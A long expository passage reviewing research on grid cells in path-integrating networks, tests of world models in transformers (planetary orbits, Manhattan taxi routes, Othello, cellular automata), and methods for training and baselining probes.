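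Both groups agree that many other transformations of a unit's summed input contain a cubic term and should have the same effect as non-negative firing. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a slightly shifted tanh, an S-shaped function whose values can be negative. The theory is also less reliable here than on frequency, since non-negative networks in their tests learned square lattices as well as hexagonal ones.

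### A worked example

The following example is not in any of the papers. It applies the theory to a two-dimensional floor, with a central bump of width σE = 0.12 m, the value that favoured grids in the sweep, and a surround of width σI = 0.24 m. Suppose that each Gaussian has a total volume of 1, so that the wider bump is also lower. The amplitude of each wave in the target is then

F(k) = exp(−σE²k²/2) − exp(−σI²k²/2)

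At k = 0 both terms equal 1 and cancel. At high frequencies both are close to zero. In between, F reaches its maximum where

k² = 2 ln(σI²/σE²) / (σI² − σE²) = 2 ln 4 / 0.0432 ≈ 64.2

This gives k ≈ 8.0 radians per metre and a wavelength of about 0.78 m. Neighbouring points of a hexagonal lattice are 2/√3 wavelengths apart, so the predicted spacing is about 0.91 m. An ideal lattice with this spacing has about seven points in the 2.2-metre arena. Doubling both widths halves k and doubles the spacing to 1.81 m, so fewer than two lattice points fit. With a plain Gaussian, F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2), which is largest at k = 0 for any width.

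The relative heights of the two bumps matter as much as their widths. The next table keeps the widths at 0.12 and 0.24 m and varies the ratio of the central bump's height to the surround's. The side peak is the strongest nonzero frequency.

| Height ratio, centre to surround | Power at zero, relative to the side peak | Lattice spacing at the side peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 | 0.64 m |
| 2 | about 7 | 0.74 m |
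| 3.57 | 0.07 | 0.87 m |
| 4 | 0 | 0.91 m |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.28 m |

At a ratio of 1, the flat map has a hundred times the power of any lattice. The target also hardly resembles a place cell. The two Gaussians cancel at the preferred spot and the wider one is larger everywhere else, so the cell has a ring of reduced activity and no central bump. At a ratio of 4, the power at zero frequency vanishes, because one Gaussian is twice as wide as the other and so covers four times the area. By the same arithmetic, the side peak has more power than zero frequency at any ratio from about 2.8 to 16, although above roughly 13 its wavelength no longer fits into the arena.

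### The target in the papers and the target in the code

Schaeffer and colleagues found that three papers by Sorscher, Nayebi and others described a difference of Gaussians with both heights set to 1 (the first row of the table), but the code used a difference of softmaxes, which neither the main texts nor the supplements mentioned. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target that the papers described, over a range of widths, no grids appeared.

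The example suggests why the substitution mattered so much. A softmax divides each place cell's bump by the sum of all the cells' bumps at that position. When the bumps are twice as wide, about four times as many cells contribute to that sum, so each bump ends up about a quarter as high. Away from the walls, the difference of softmaxes is therefore close to a difference of Gaussians with a ratio of 4, the one value that removes the flat map. A reader would have concluded that the result was false after building the model from its published description, but true after running the code.

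Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the theory's predictions by keeping the two widths at their best values and varying the heights. They found no lattices where the theory predicts none, but most networks also scored no better than filtered noise where it predicts lattices. They searched this second region more densely, with heights close to those that the softmax produces, and one run in 1,086, with a ratio of about 3.57, did as well as the softmax networks. Two other runs with the same settings but different seeds failed.

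A side peak higher than the value at zero is thus necessary in these experiments but far from sufficient. One reason is that the theory describes the best possible set of maps for rebuilding a fixed target, but not how a recurrent network reaches them from random weights when it receives only velocities. Schaeffer and colleagues list the assumptions needed to apply the theory to such a network, and some clearly fail. For example, the derivation requires that no two units' maps overlap, yet trained networks contain several units with the same lattice in the same position, and a real module contains many cells whose maps overlap heavily.

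The heights can't fully explain the softmax's success either, or more of those 1,086 runs would have worked. The walls may also contribute. Near a wall, a softmax divides by a smaller sum, so the centre and surround still cancel there, while Gaussians of fixed height do not. This is only a guess, but testing it would take little compute.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) argued in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids emerge robustly wherever the theory predicts them and nowhere else. The experiments with varied heights contradict the claim that grids emerge robustly where predicted, but support the claim that they emerge nowhere else. The second claim is more useful for judging a claim of emergence because it identifies a property the target must have for the lattice to form.

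The theory applies to animals only if real place cells have the properties it requires. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, checked two of these properties against recordings. The first is that the place cell population represents all parts of the floor in the same way, which allows Σ to act as a filter, and the second is that each cell has a surround. They found evidence against both and concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

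### What path integration adds

If the target can produce hexagons without any movement, what does path integration contribute? Dorrell and Whittington reviewed two decades of theory with this question in mind. In their account, a theory of grid cells must account for four facts: the lattice is hexagonal, the cells in a module fire on shifted copies of one lattice, there are several modules, and partner cells fire on the same lattice but only when the animal faces a particular way.

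Path integration accounts for the second fact. Dorrell and Whittington write the requirement as

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x

Here g(x) is the activity of all the units at position x, and W is a set of weights that may depend on the step Δx but not on the animal's position. Two units that follow the sine and cosine of the same wave meet this requirement, because after a step each unit's new value is a weighted sum of the two old values, with weights that depend only on the step. Each additional wave needs another pair of units, so a limited number of units can represent only a few waves. Shifted copies of a hexagonal lattice all consist of the same three waves, while a copy rotated by 30 degrees needs three new ones.

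In these models, only path integration favours alignment. Each grid cell has the same activity at many places, so it can't distinguish them, and in an aligned module every cell has this problem with the same places. Rotating some of the lattices would let the cells together tell those places apart. Dorrell and Whittington argue that a code designed only to locate the animal would therefore never look like a grid module, which makes alignment the best sign that grid cells serve path integration. Path integration has a smaller role here than in the early papers, but the argument for it is stronger.

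### Losses without place cells

Newer models avoid the artificial place cells. Many use a conformal loss, which trains the network so that when the animal moves a little, the activity changes in proportion to the distance moved, in every direction and everywhere in the room. Dorrell and Whittington report that Pettersen and colleagues got hexagonal lattices by combining such a loss with non-negative activity and a penalty on total activity, without a place-cell target or path integration.

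Dorrell and Whittington show that the conformal loss is another bandpass filter, so the result still depends on the researcher's choices, even though this loss seems to remove them. The loss compares only places closer together than some distance σ, which the researcher sets. A wave with a frequency much lower than 1/σ hardly changes over that distance, so it does nothing to lower the loss. A wave with a very high frequency gives neighbouring places representations that are too different. The loss therefore favours a frequency in between, and the lattice spacing grows with σ, just as it grew with the width of the place cells. The lattices also have the same flaw as before: they fall into groups rotated by about 30 degrees until the network has to path integrate as well. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a hexagonal lattice which loss produced it.

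A network needs a different kind of loss to produce several modules. One module with a spacing of 0.5 m has the same activity at two places half a metre apart along its axis. Adding a second module with a spacing of 0.7 m distinguishes them, and along a line the combined pattern repeats only every 3.5 m. To read out the position, however, a later stage has to detect a particular combination of active cells, which a weighted sum cannot do. Combining modules therefore does not reduce losses that reward weighted sums, including those for every place-cell target discussed so far.

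Dorrell and Whittington proposed a nonlinear loss in earlier work. Each pair of places contributes a term

exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is now a distance between two states of the network. The term is 1 when the two places have identical activity, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at a distance of 3σ. Once two places are 3σ apart, separating them further gains almost nothing, and training concentrates on places that the network still confuses. They computed the best non-negative code for each combination of loss and task, with fewer units than positions to encode:

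| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of aligned grid cells |

When there are more units than positions, all four combinations give place cells. The number of units is therefore another choice that affects the outcome, though a researcher might easily set it based only on the computing power available.

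Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models whose best solution has several modules, their own and one that Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues published in 2023. Both use this kind of nonlinear loss. Other models have several modules because their designers divided the units into modules beforehand. The unified theory can also yield more than one spacing, but Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would imply hundreds of spacings for a network with 4,096 units and Gaussian targets, whereas a rodent has between four and eight modules.

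### The units that do the integrating

A network with an aligned module may not use it to path integrate. In the standard recurrent networks that Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues studied, the striped units described earlier, known as band cells, seem to perform the path integration instead.

According to Dorrell and Whittington, Chu and colleagues later worked out how the network forms the grid pattern. The network splits two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems. For each of two directions, a group of units forms a ring, and a bump of activity travels around it as the animal moves. The bump returns to the same units after each full circuit, so every unit in the ring fires at regular intervals along one direction, which appears as stripes on its firing map. The network then combines these striped units, or band cells, into grid units because the loss, with its built-in filter,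 rewards a hexagonal pattern.

The brain seems to perform path integration differently. In the leading hand-built models, each grid cell excites partner cells that share its lattice but respond to only one heading, and each partner projects back to the grid cell whose lattice lies one step further in that direction. When the animal heads east, the east-facing partners become more active and shift the grid cells' activity east. Connections that Vollan and colleagues estimated from recordings fit this wiring. In that circuit, removing the grid cells would stop path integration. No trained network has reproduced the partner cells in that role, and Dorrell and Whittington list the discrepancy as an open problem. It undermines any inference from the trained network to the function of grid cells, because the network's grid units are at the end of the calculation, while the animal's are in the middle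 of it.

### How far the two sides agree

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that recurrent networks robustly learn grid cells when their training combines path integration, an accurate code for position and biological constraints, mainly non-negative and low activity. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that networks trained to path integrate almost never learn grid cells unless researchers build them in. The two conclusions are compatible if Dorrell and Whittington's conditions include the more specific requirements used in newer, successful models, such as a fixed overall level of activity and a loss that acts directly on the hidden units' code for position. Path integration, accuracy and non-negative activity are not enough by themselves, because many of the networks that failed in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep tracked position accurately, and some of those also had non-negative units.

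The two groups also list similar requirements for grids. At the end of their 2022 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues guessed that grids would need non-negative activity, a path-integrating code that works the same way everywhere, very many distinguishable positions, resistance to errors and information spread evenly across cells. The multi-module model they published a year later follows this list closely. Both groups regard place cells with surrounds as implausible, so neither now defends the target that produced the best-known grids.

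They still disagree about how much the successes prove. Dorrell and Whittington take it as a sign of robustness that different models express the three ingredients in different ways. But these are mostly published models that produced grids, designed by people who knew what grid cells look like. That is weaker evidence than a sweep that includes the failures. Dorrell and Whittington also concede that the exact set of necessary constraints is unclear, especially for standard recurrent networks, which makes "robustly" a strong word. In one place they write that networks trained to path integrate "naturally generate a module of grid cells". Schaeffer and colleagues objected to this kind of sentence because it names the task and omits the other conditions.

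Researchers can answer the charge that they worked backwards from a known result by showing that their theory also correctly predicts something they did not adjust it to fit. Dorrell and Whittington report one such case, in which the arguments that predict several modules also imply that successive modules should be rotated by small angles relative to each other, and recordings show these rotations.

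*eLife* published three reviews with the article, and some of their objections concern the synthesis. One reviewer questioned the perfect alignment on which the case for path integration rests. In recordings that Redman and colleagues analysed in 2025, cells within a module differed slightly but consistently in orientation and spacing, so real modules may be better at locating the animal than idealised ones. Dorrell and Whittington replied that recurrent networks trained to path integrate show similar small variations, and that even careful measurements have not found the 30-degree offsets that appear without path integration. This seems a good answer, because slight misalignment is very different from two separate groups of lattices.

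The same reviewer suggested that if path integration and efficiency already explain one module, several modules might call for a different theory rather than another term in the loss. Dorrell and Whittington answered that theirs is the simplest account available and that they know of no worked-out alternative, but acknowledged that they could be wrong. The reviewer's objection is harder to dismiss, because the field got into difficulty by adding terms until the output matched the data. The reviewer also noted that grids become irregular in very large or three-dimensional spaces, where animals still keep track of their position to some extent. Dorrell and Whittington cited recent work suggesting that three-dimensional grids are a sequence of two-dimensional ones, and promised to discuss the problem in a revision.

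Researchers could settle much of the remaining disagreement with a parameter sweep. They would train networks with the combined losses while varying the conformal distance σ, the number of units, the strength of each term and the seed, and report how many networks develop aligned modules. They would also have to remove the grid units from the successful networks and check whether those networks can still path integrate.

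## Test reports of a missing world model in the same way

A researcher who had run the grid-cell sweep with coordinates as the only target would have found no lattices, and might have concluded that path-integrating networks cannot develop grid cells. Reports that a representation is missing therefore need the same scrutiny as reports that one emerged. The best-known cases in AI concern world models, which are internal representations of an environment's possible states and the rules for how they change.

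### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has found Newton's laws. Kepler's ellipses predicted orbits well decades before Newton explained them with a force, so accurate predictions don't settle the question. In their method, the inductive bias probe, they fine-tune the network (continue its training) on a few examples of a new quantity that depends only on the state of the world, then study its guesses for other inputs. If the network has organised its inputs by state, those guesses should depend on state too.

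The simplest case is an agent on a line of five positions that starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this for 100 sets of labels. A same-state score measures how consistently the copies give the same answer to sequences that end in the same state. A different-state score measures how often they give different answers to sequences that end in different states. On both scales, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

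For the orbits, they trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. It had 109 million weights and learned from 10 million simulated sequences. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, supplying the true force vector at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points.

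In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. Searches on five samples gave five different formulas, three of which did not contain the distance. When the predictions came from a simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

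The searches show that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, but this goes too far. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and differed only in which points the researchers drew. When no short formula fits well, such a search can easily return different formulas for different samples.

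The comparison with the nearest-neighbour method is also uneven. That method received each planet's mass, while the network could not infer the mass from positions because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The force-vector test avoids the problem because they rescaled each orbit's largest force to 1, and the network failed that test too. It also failed when they retrained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

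### Lattice and Othello results

Vafa and colleagues ran the label test on five architectures, using the line of positions (which they call a lattice) and the board game Othello. All the networks had learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The results for the transformer depend on which readout one trusts:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same-state score | 0.268 | 0.483 |
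| Lattice, different-state score | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Othello, same-state score | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Othello, different-state score | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Learning which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Learning which half of the board has more black pieces | 85.5% | 96.5% |

On the label test, training on Othello moves made the transformer no better at extrapolating from the board and somewhat worse at telling boards apart. But the same training made it much better at learning two new tasks whose answers depend only on the board. The network must therefore have learned something useful about the position, even if not the complete board. This may have been the set of legal moves, since the fine-tuned copies were more likely to give two different boards the same answer when the boards allowed the same moves.

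The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's different-state score on Othello rose from 0.363 to 0.853 and its same-state score fell from 0.862 to 0.578. No setting gave high values for both, so the conclusion that the network does not extrapolate from the full board depends less on the amount of data than any particular score does.

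*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can also overwrite the network's internal representation of physics, and recommends fitting probes to the frozen network's activity instead. This matters if the question is what the network already contains. Vafa and colleagues were asking how a network behaves when people adapt it to new tasks, which is how people use such models, and fine-tuning is the right test of that.

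### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released orbit network to find the cause of its failure. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Every token starts with a random list of numbers, its embedding, so the embeddings don't initially reflect that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear readout of position from the embeddings had an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues considered this map too poor to yield distances, and therefore forces. The network still predicted well, so later layers may have partly compensated.

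They then changed the setup in several steps, using simpler data.

**Fewer bins.** In small networks trained on sine waves, the unexplained share of position followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Halving the bins cuts the unexplained share by about 60%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 55%. Too few bins make the predictions coarse.

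Researchers can instead give the network x and y as continuous numbers and train it with squared error. The network's map of space is then perfect, but only because the researchers supplied it in the input.

Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that this happened because each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to correct such errors. Without noise, bins could do better when data were plentiful, but with well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates did better at every amount of data.

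**A shorter past.** Even with these repairs, the network's activity did not encode the force precisely. Liu and colleagues then limited how many past positions it could see, and fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the orbit:

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Better |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Worse |

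They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

### Whether this rescues the claim

Someone who had never heard of Newton could have justified the continuous coordinates and the noise, because together they improve prediction. The limit of two positions has no such justification. Liu and colleagues chose it because Newton's law is a second-order equation, in which the current and previous positions determine the next one:

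next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees a hundred positions can predict the next one by extending the curve, but a network that sees only two has to work out the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. Restricting the input to two positions therefore favors a representation of force, much as the surround in the grid-cell targets favors grid cells.

Restricting the network to two positions also relies on a simplification in the data. Every star in Liu and colleagues' orbits pulls with the same strength, so a planet's position determines its acceleration. In the original data, the stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. Two snapshots give a planet's position and approximate velocity, but not how hard its star pulls, so a network would need at least a third snapshot to predict those orbits.

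In Liu and colleagues' favour, they never gave the network a formula for gravity. The assumptions they did build in, smoothness in space and dependence on the recent past, hold for many physical systems and are much weaker than those in earlier programs that recovered physical laws. The original setup wasn't neutral either, since it hid from the network which positions were neighbours. A failure under those conditions is weak evidence about transformers in general.

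Vafa and colleagues can fairly answer that they were testing the hope that predicting sequences leads a model to the underlying laws. Liu and colleagues' own results count against that hope, because the network that predicted better represented force less precisely. Vafa and colleagues had also written that building in assumptions about a domain was a promising way to improve such models, and Liu and colleagues agree.

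*From Kepler to Newton* therefore shows that a transformer can come to encode force, but not that learning to predict orbits causes it to. Even the first claim needs more controls. In these data, force depends only on the planet's position, and Liu and colleagues report the best probe score from any layer without a matching score from an untrained network. They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test behind the original verdict. A good probe score can't replace that test. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with an artificial model that stored the exact state of a simulated cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of how they would move. Its probe score stayed perfect however inaccurate its predictions became.

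An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of one planet around one star. So finding that the Keplerian network has no Newtonian force doesn't show that it has no world model.

### Taxi routes and the choice of training data

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier negative report in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on lists of turns through Manhattan, and also tested transformers that another group had trained on Othello games. Nearly all of the networks' preferred next turns were legal, but the paper shows that this can be weak evidence of a world model. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

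The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. In the compression test, two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. They sampled 30 continuations after the first route. The network failed if, after the second route, it gave any turn in those continuations a probability below 0.01. A distinction test checked whether the network could tell different states apart.

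| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Networks trained on aimless behaviour recovered far more structure than those trained on sensible routes or expert games. One reason may be that experts rarely make legal but bad moves, so a network that imitates them gives such moves low probabilities, which the test counts as rejections. But the difference also appeared in a test without a probability threshold, in which the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones. The network trained on championship games completed 5% of its games legally, and the one trained on synthetic games completed 97%.

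The taxi comparison is confounded by the amount of data, because the random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest routes only 120 million. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) varied both the size and the kind of data in chess. More data helped with both random and human games. The paper's strongest opponent chose the legal move most likely to make the network reply with an illegal one. Starting from openings in the training data, it defeated the network trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, but the one trained on 16 million human games less than 40% of the time. This reverses the 2024 ranking. However, the failure rate of the network trained on human games rose to 86% when each player first made 30 random moves, so its apparent grasp of the rules had depended heavily on familiar positions.

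### A map behind the bad directions

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. The map contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the network was very far from recovering Manhattan's layout. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's internal activity and found an accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from this activity at least 90% of the time. They then edited the activity to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that was correct from the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted randomly chosen intersections.

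Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad directions to a weakened signal for the current intersection and interference from signals for other intersections. This happens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are rare in the training data. In 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, the network always encoded the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the encoded intersection remained correct in 99.8% of cases. Strengthening the correct signal throughout repaired only part of the failure, raising the score from 0.524 to 0.691.

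Vafa and colleagues defined recovery by behaviour, requiring the network to accept exactly the legal routes. Their verdict is correct under that definition, but their further claim that the network's internal map is incoherent does not hold. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) argues similarly that a wrong video need not mean that a video model lacks the physical law.

The reply works only for the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on plain shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on shortest routes with simulated traffic. This second network had the same architecture as the random-walk network, which suggests that the training data caused the difference. The training objective also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) improved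 compression on the taxi task by training networks to predict several turns at once.

### How many setups a negative report needs

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) shows that a single failure can be misleading. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells that all change according to one local rule. The networks were given eight frames generated by an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. Standard transformers with two, four, six and eight layers succeeded in 25.8%, 85.6%, 37.3% and 52.7% of cases. At the two largest sizes, one seed in three never got beyond guessing from general frequencies. Depending on the size and seed, a researcher who trained only one network could have reported near-success or complete failure.

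Guo and Liu then gave the two-layer network direct access to each cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame, which raised its success rate from 25.8% to 99.9%. They knew the rules were local when they chose this change, and they describe its effect modestly: "Structure buys reliability, not capability". Before the experiments, they had registered two predictions about the standard transformer, both of which were wrong. They had expected it to stay near zero on unfamiliar rules and its accuracy to rise steadily with size.

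## Choose the readout and set a baseline for a probe score

The claims that transformers encode force or a map of Manhattan rest largely on probes. A probe is a trained model, so its score depends on how researchers build and train it as well as on the network. The score also means little without a baseline, which is the score a probe could reach if the network did not perform the computation researchers are looking for. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two groups probed the same network and disagreed about whether a linear probe could read the state of the board from it.

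### Training a probe

Researchers train a probe after the network has been trained. They freeze the network's weights, run many inputs through it, record one layer's activity for each input, and label each record with the true value of the quantity. They then train the probe on most of these records to predict the label from the activity, and score it on the rest.

An Othello square is empty, black or white. For one square, a linear probe calculates

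probabilities = softmax(Wx)

where x is the layer's activity (512 numbers in Othello-GPT), W is a table of 3 × 512 weights, and the softmax turns the three sums into probabilities that add up to 1. A nonlinear probe has hidden units of its own:

probabilities = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The hidden units give the probe more capacity. It can then find information stored in awkward formats, but it can also do some of the computation itself.

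Researchers also choose which layer to probe. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, reads the activity after layer 5 because probes are accurate there. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy is a sensible way to find where the model represents the board, but the reported score will be a little too high if it comes from the same data used to pick the best of eight layers.

The split between training and test data can also inflate a score. In *Emergent World Representations*, the first study of Othello-GPT, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) assigned individual positions to the two sets at random. Positions one move apart in the same game have nearly the same board, so a probe can be tested on boards almost identical to ones it was trained on. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) avoided this problem by keeping all positions from a game in the same set. Garg also avoided inflating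 the score through the choice of layer, by choosing it on games not used for the final score.

Less visible settings also affect a probe's score. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including the penalty on large weights, the optimizer, when training stops and how classes of unequal size are handled. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how much the penalty alone can change the score. They used linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in simple drawings from the activity of a vision network. With a fixed penalty, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one. When they chose the penalty based on the data, the untrained network's score doubled to 0.66, and the trained network's advantage shrank from a factor of 2.7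 to about 1.4.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

Research on language produced the first widely used remedy for probes that do the work themselves. Suppose a probe labels "walk" as a verb. It may have read the word's grammatical role from the network's activity, or it may have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined

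selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and preferred probes for which this difference is large. For labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy. On a harder task, finding the grammatical links between words, nonlinear probes were more accurate, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective at little cost. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, often did not help.

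Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises, so the control task hardly resembles the real one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its new probe reached about 94% on parts of speech but also 74% on the control task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity relies on the assumption that the network's activity contains nothing that helps a probe learn random labels. But when the activity clearly identifies each word, any set of word labels is easier to learn, so a high control score can reflect the network as well as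 the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activity instead of accuracy, which penalises a probe for the effort it needs as well as for its mistakes.

A control is more informative when researchers design it to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when transplanted into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26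 in another, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Control tasks show what a probe can learn for itself, but not how much of the answer is already obvious from simple information about the input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addressed this by training one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the network's activity:

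conditional gain = score(baseline and activity) − score(baseline)

Both probes receive the baseline, so activity that only repeats the baseline's information doesn't improve the score. The baseline was the network's first layer, which represents each word without its context. Probing a deeper layer and the first layer separately and comparing their scores would be unfair, because the deeper layer may have lost some information about the word while gaining information about its context. The conditional method revealed more new information in deeper layers than separate comparisons had suggested.

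### How Othello-GPT became a test case

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but finding the discs' current colours requires working through every flip.

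Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the names of the squares played and not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% for the untrained network. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

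Their probes gave these lowest error rates across the layers:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. The first column is partial evidence against this, since the same probe could not work out the board from an untrained network's scrambled record of the moves. But the trained network could still have done only part of the computation, with the probe doing the rest.

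The interventions were stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe read a different colour there. Later layers tended to restore the original colour, so the researchers repeated the change at each layer from the middle of the network onwards. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and wrongly included moves as errors. In 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

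They compared these edits with no edit, but not with random changes of equal size. This omission matters less than usual here because the prediction was so specific. A random change might easily alter the network's moves, but it would hardly ever produce the correct list of legal moves for a particular new board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right for 99.6% of squares at the best layer. With the old labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%.

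Both sets of labels describe the same board, and a little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If a network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read m but cannot multiply it by t. It can still tell which squares are empty. About half are, averaged over a game, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses all the colours scores about 75%, very close to what the linear probes achieved with the old labels.

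The linear result also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was as good as the step-by-step method. Pushing the activity towards "empty" to erase a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

They concluded that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. But the choice of labels is also a researcher degree of freedom. Someone who keeps relabelling a quantity until a linear probe succeeds will sometimes find a labelling that works by chance. The interventions and a replication make chance very unlikely here. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and found nearly the same gap, with linear probes reaching at most 75.8%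 on the old labels and 99.5% on the new ones.

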